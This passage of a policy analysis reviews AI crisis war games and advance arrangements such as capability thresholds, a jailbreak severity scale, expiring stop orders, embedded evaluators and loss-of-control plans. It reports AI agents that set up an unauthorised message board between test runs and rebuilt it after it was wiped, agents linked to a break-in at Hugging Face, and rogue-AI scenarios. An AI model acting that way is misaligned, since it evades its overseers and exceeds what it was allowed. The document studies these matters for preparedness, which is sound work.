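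In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model from a publicly funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants spent time arguing about whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They couldn't judge the model's risks independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to disclose. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a product it could not control.

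In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it. Participants lost most of their leverage, because putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning to the public.

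Shamir and colleagues' summary gives joint findings for the three sessions and does not compare the countries. Such a comparison would have been unreliable because, with only one session in each country, a difference between the French and Dutch groups could come from national institutions or simply from who attended. The scenarios help explain why the Europeans argued about different things than the American groups did. In Robot Insurgency, nobody knew who the attacker was, whereas the Europeans knew that criminals were misusing FlowGPT and had to decide how serious the misuse was.

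### Which findings recur?

The shortage of independent technical knowledge came up in more settings than any other problem. American participants wanted such knowledge to identify a rogue AI and to check a company's claim to have built AGI, and European participants wanted it to assess a model that criminals already had. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, a synthesis of games about job losses and corporate power, likewise recommends that governments evaluate frontier models themselves instead of relying on developers' reports.

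The lack of a ready plan also came up in an exercise outside RAND. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington in which players received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possibility.

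In a second RAND scenario, China spreads propaganda about AI and job losses and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players in seven games also struggled to establish who was responsible and decide on a response quickly enough to be useful. They worried that state and local officials would face the attacks first, without clear information from federal agencies.

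Other findings each depend on a single scenario. Only the European exercises made the government a sponsor of the dangerous model, and the argument about civilians destroying robots could arise only in a scenario that included rogue robots.

RAND's syntheses can make the evidence look broader than it is, because adding up their totals would probably count some games twice. The syntheses on loss of control and economic effects cover 26 games each, but both include the Business and Civil Society scenario over overlapping periods. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games, and probably shares some with the loss-of-control synthesis, which includes a scenario on European energy.

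### How much weight can the exercises bear?

The main strength of these exercises is the people who take part. The Robot Insurgency participants included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from departments that would handle a real crisis. But only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted of 11 officials, while another had one official among 12 people. The three European groups consisted entirely of senior officials, so they better represent the people who would decide.

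Some findings also follow from how the organisers wrote the scenario. Smith and colleagues deliberately left the attacker unidentified in the first turn and made the response to that uncertainty one of the decisions, so it isn't surprising that participants asked for a faster way to identify attackers. Their preference for incompatible responses is more informative, because they had to work out for themselves what each culprit would require. The European organisers based their exercises on the second *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that tests may miss dangerous abilities, and Stephen Clare, one of the report's writers, helped run the exercises. The participants' finding that they couldn't reliably evaluate FlowGPT therefore partly reflects what the organisers had assumed from the start.

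RAND's method also tends to produce wish lists, because the analysts look for abilities and plans that participants wanted, including some that the discussion only implied, and nobody in the room has to pay for them. Someone playing a minister can ask for a new technical unit without taking the money and staff from something else, which a real minister would have to do. Participants also don't lose an election, a job or a relative if the group chooses badly.

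The exercises involved few groups, which limits what they can show about how officials tend to respond. If only half of all such groups would choose a particular response, four independent groups would still all choose it about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and three groups 12.5% of the time. Agreement across every run is decent evidence that a reaction is common, but not that it is nearly universal. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between games, so the four runs were not exact repetitions.

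Girven writes that the series is beginning to show how decision quality changes as technology speeds up, but the Robot Insurgency games can't show this because nobody scored the decisions or compared groups under different conditions. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, complained to Hurley that many company exercises end up as "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" without a measurable outcome. RAND's games have a clearer purpose, and Smith and colleagues usefully suggest giving future groups the ability to analyse and trace the attack quickly. If RAND gave that ability to a randomly chosen half of a few dozen groups, it could learn whether better information changes decisions or only makes people more confident in them.

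A game with an active opponent gives some feedback on a group's choices. In *Red Kraken*, a game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, two teams competed over ten possible targets in US transport. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI systems that can be tricked with malicious instructions. The American team spread its defences across both groups, and the attackers concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. A team can learn from this that it spread its defences too thin, though the size of the damage depends on the designers' rules.

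### Compared with the summer of 2026

None of these organisers appears to have checked its findings against the events of summer 2026, and most finished too early to do so. RAND had run the games in its loss-of-control synthesis by February and the economic games by May. The European results came out on 1 July, the day after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5. Defense One (2026) reported that US lawmakers took part that month in a war game with invented AI-enabled attacks on transport, and that Representative Michael McCaul spoke of the damage Mythos, a real model, could do in the wrong hands.

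AI companies hold exercises of their own. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware), citing Axios, describes private planning at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for a rogue AI that disrupts banks, telecommunications or power. The planners also consider how to inform Congress afterwards. Because this work is private, outsiders can't compare it with what happened either.

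The July attack on Hugging Face fits the Robot Insurgency findings fairly well, though on a much smaller scale. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. Officials would have needed private companies to tell them what had happened, as participants in the game expected. But the attack does not test the game's most interesting result, because nobody died and the US government did not have to choose between confronting China and asking for its help.

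The Fable 5 decision fits less well. Officials in the exercises wanted independent analysis of technical claims they couldn't check. In June the Trump administration restricted the model without, as far as the public knows, waiting for any such analysis. The Europeans in the exercises also hesitated to act against a national champion, while officials in Washington forced one of America's leading AI companies to switch off its newest product. The comparison is limited because the people and the problem were different, and the European governments had a financial stake in the fictional developer. Still, officials may not wait in a real crisis for the analysis they ask for in an exercise.

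The Treasury and Commerce secretaries led the Fable decision. A year earlier, RAND had invited people from both departments to the Robot Insurgency games. Smith and colleagues don't name the participants, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone who took part was advising either secretary in June.

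## Which arrangements made in advance help?

Officials in the exercises kept asking for thresholds, plans and trustworthy facts that someone should have prepared earlier. Arrangements made in advance can settle part of a decision before officials are under pressure from a launch date or a frightened minister. But they may not suit the crisis that occurs, and most of the arrangements for AI have little or no record of use in an emergency.

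### Triggers fixed beforehand

After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day, American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices fall by a set amount. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people write such rules in calm periods so that nobody has to make the decision during a panic.

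The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The index did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days. But the group was judging its own industry's rule, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

China's version took effect on 4 January 2016 and lasted four days. A 5% fall in an index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the markets for the day. Prices hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January they hit both within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can, which pushes prices towards the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a mathematical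 model to show that a breaker can make prices reach the limit more often. China's two limits were also so close together that traders could expect a second halt after the first. There were other reasons for Chinese shares to fall that week, including a weakening currency, so the trial can't show how much the rule added to the fall.

Capability thresholds are meant to serve the same purpose for AI but are much harder to measure. An exchange can read its index exactly, whereas a company has to estimate a model's ability from a sample of tasks. Suppose the trigger is a 50% success rate at some kind of hacking, and the model's true rate is 55%. On a test of 50 tasks, it will score below 50% about one time in five. If the company runs three such tests with fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 50% rises to about 48%. Fixing the tasks and the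 number of runs beforehand would prevent this increase.

An AI company can rewrite its own thresholds, unlike traders subject to a circuit breaker. Anthropic did so when it replaced its 2025 policy within nine months of relying on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that even firm rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", because somebody still has to define, measure and verify the trigger. AI companies and their users could also rush to act before a limit takes effect. A company could release a model just before a decisive test, and people who expect a model to be withdrawn could hurry to download its weights.

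### A common scale for jailbreaks

Sometimes a committee has to judge a single hole in a model's safeguards rather than the whole model. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria for the severity scale that it had begun drafting with other companies after the dispute over Fable 5:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
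- Ease of weaponization: how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Anthropic called the scale a work in progress and promised more details. The June proposal has no points or weights. It specifies a response only for the most severe class, which includes jailbreaks that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For that class, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

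Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A tester finds a prompt that gets a model to write working attacks on one brand of hospital software, which no other public model can do. An expert needs about 40 attempts to make it work, and nobody else knows the prompt. Two days later, somebody posts it online with a script that makes the attempts automatically. The table compares the situations before and after the post with that of an old, widely known prompt that only gets the model to explain attacks anyone can look up.

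| Invented finding | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompt | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Same prompt, posted with a script | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Old prompt that adds nothing new | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

When news of the first prompt spreads, its score doubles even though the model hasn't changed, so a committee has to rescore findings as they become more widely known. Simply adding the scores also ranks the harmless old prompt above the secret one. The committee can avoid this misranking by considering capability gain first and stopping there if it is zero.

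In June, Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do what the jailbreak had achieved, which counts as a low capability gain on this scale. Officials who worried about harder targets would have wanted to know more about breadth. A scale would have shown both sides which tests to run, but it would not have settled their argument or covered the suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

The companies drafting the scale also make the products it will rate, and they benefit from how it scores jailbreaks. The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak scores lower each time a rival releases a stronger model. Comparing it with the tools available on a fixed date would prevent this.

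### Stops that expire

American courts can stop someone quickly and examine the case afterwards. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side if the harm would happen before they could be heard. An order issued without hearing them lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or they consent to an extension. Whoever asked for the order must argue for a longer one at a hearing, or the judge has to lift it.

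Expiry dates are much less effective when the official who imposed a measure can also renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than 40 years.

An order against an AI model could expire after five days unless a body other than the one that issued it had seen the result of a specified test and agreed to extend the order. The order against Fable 5 instead ran "until further notice". The main danger of an expiry date is that the order ends while the hazard remains, because the testers ran late or the company was slow to hand over evidence. The rule could pause the five-day limit while testers wait for the company.

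Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require a judge's review before the government could block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to show a federal judge in Washington a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Officials would have to write down their evidence, and the company could answer it. But the officials who stopped Anthropic in June 2026 would have struggled to meet that standard, because they had one reported jailbreak and no known victim. Congress could instead set a lower standard for a stop of a few days and keep the high one for anything longer.

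Permissions can also expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI agent to have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running, though they call the figure rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

### Evaluators already in the building

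Five days is very little time for outsiders who have never seen a company's test records. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access, and OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

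Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to publish them. OpenAI had so far only promised a matching step, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes TechCrunch's report on the October announcement.

A separate METR study, which began before these pledges, shows how redaction can make findings harder for outsiders to check. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders,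 accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show others how to develop AI faster. He may be right, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A board member or regulator with access to the full version could make better use of it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where there is some evidence that examiners limit risk-taking. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied American savings banks whose regional supervisory office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its examiners. These banks then took more risks than comparable banks elsewhere. But bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Rosenbacke and colleagues would at least give evaluators a set process for raising a concern. It would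 go first to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step.

In an emergency, six independent researchers who already know where an AI lab's records are could probably answer in an afternoon a question that would take a new team weeks. They are probably too few for a full audit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and said he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

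Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share its outlook. When David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, he found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce the problem, but with each move they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful when time is short.

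### Plans for losing control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if people could no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. It found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that companies write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and consider mandatory reporting.

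Written plans can help people under severe time pressure. In an experiment that Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published in 2013, 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated emergencies, some with crisis checklists and some without. They missed 6% of the essential steps with checklists and 23% without. But doctors already know how to respond to a cardiac arrest, while nobody has a proven list of steps for responding to an AI that is spreading through networks.

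A plan can still specify who must hear about a warning sign and how soon. If OpenAI had required its engineers to tell a named executive within a day about any messages between supposedly separate test runs, management could have heard about the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 before anyone understood it.

The plan also needs conditions for restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents built a new board within days of tests resuming. A plan also starts only when somebody notices a problem, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has already gained significant control over resources by then.

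Members of the US House of Representatives have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, meant to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus will use members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess the causes and inform Congress. That may improve the next law, but it gives nobody the authority to act in the first hours after a malfunction.

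### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two figures for each new generation of models. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team decided on in advance.

Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days, and its only review team needs 75 days for each. The team finishes its first review 15 days after the next model is ready, and the delay grows by 15 days with each review. After four reviews the delay is 60 days, and the team is a whole model behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They want each company to state in advance which checks it must complete before it takes the next step. They don't treat any particular ratio of review time to development time as a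 danger threshold, and in this example a second team would prevent the backlog.

METR's finding about Anthropic makes the comparison more urgent. If a company builds models twice as fast and reviews take as long as before, each review takes up twice the share of the time between models. AI may also speed up the reviews. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They expect automation to widen the gap in some ways and narrow it in others. They propose measuring how researchers spend their time, how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how many of its errors get past human reviewers. It would be a serious warning if both AI use in these decisions and the number of missed errors increased.

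A company could make its figures look better by starting the building clock late or by defining a very short review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep both clocks, though a company could start on its own by publishing its definitions with its figures. Neither figure shows that a model is safe, because a long review can still be done badly.

### Does the White House accord bind anyone?

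The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covers several of these arrangements, but it is voluntary.

The accord also had few dates for its first nine weeks. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Dates make it easier to see who has failed to act. But the companies will choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

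Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, the most substantial change so far. But Amodei had promised that access 17 days before he signed the accord, so the accord didn't cause the change, although it may keep Anthropic from reversing it.

No statute had replaced the accord by early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts but no consensus on what a final law should contain. Leading proposals include mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation, and some lawmakers want companies to keep a working "kill switch". House Republicans hoped that a bill dating from the summer would pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI, the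 government's testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto from Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

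### Objections to deciding in advance

People tend to write rules for the crisis they have just had. The companies' December commitments single out models that "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the summer's break-ins. According to Baker Botts' summary, Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, so the government apparently couldn't block a model for helping someone make a chemical weapon. Lists of dangers therefore need regular revision. Rules about who decides, how soon, and when a stop ends should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on what the danger is.

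Another objection is that people complete a checklist instead of thinking. The evidence from surgery is mixed. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where checklists had become compulsory, and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance. Staff at some hospitals may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, or the earlier study may have overstated the benefit. An AI safety committee could test how carefully its members check by occasionally planting an error in the documents they review.

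Stops arranged in advance also harm people who did nothing wrong, including security teams that use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Companies can prepare by keeping an up-to-date list of vetted defenders who would retain access during a stop, and by planning to give everyone else a weaker model. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.
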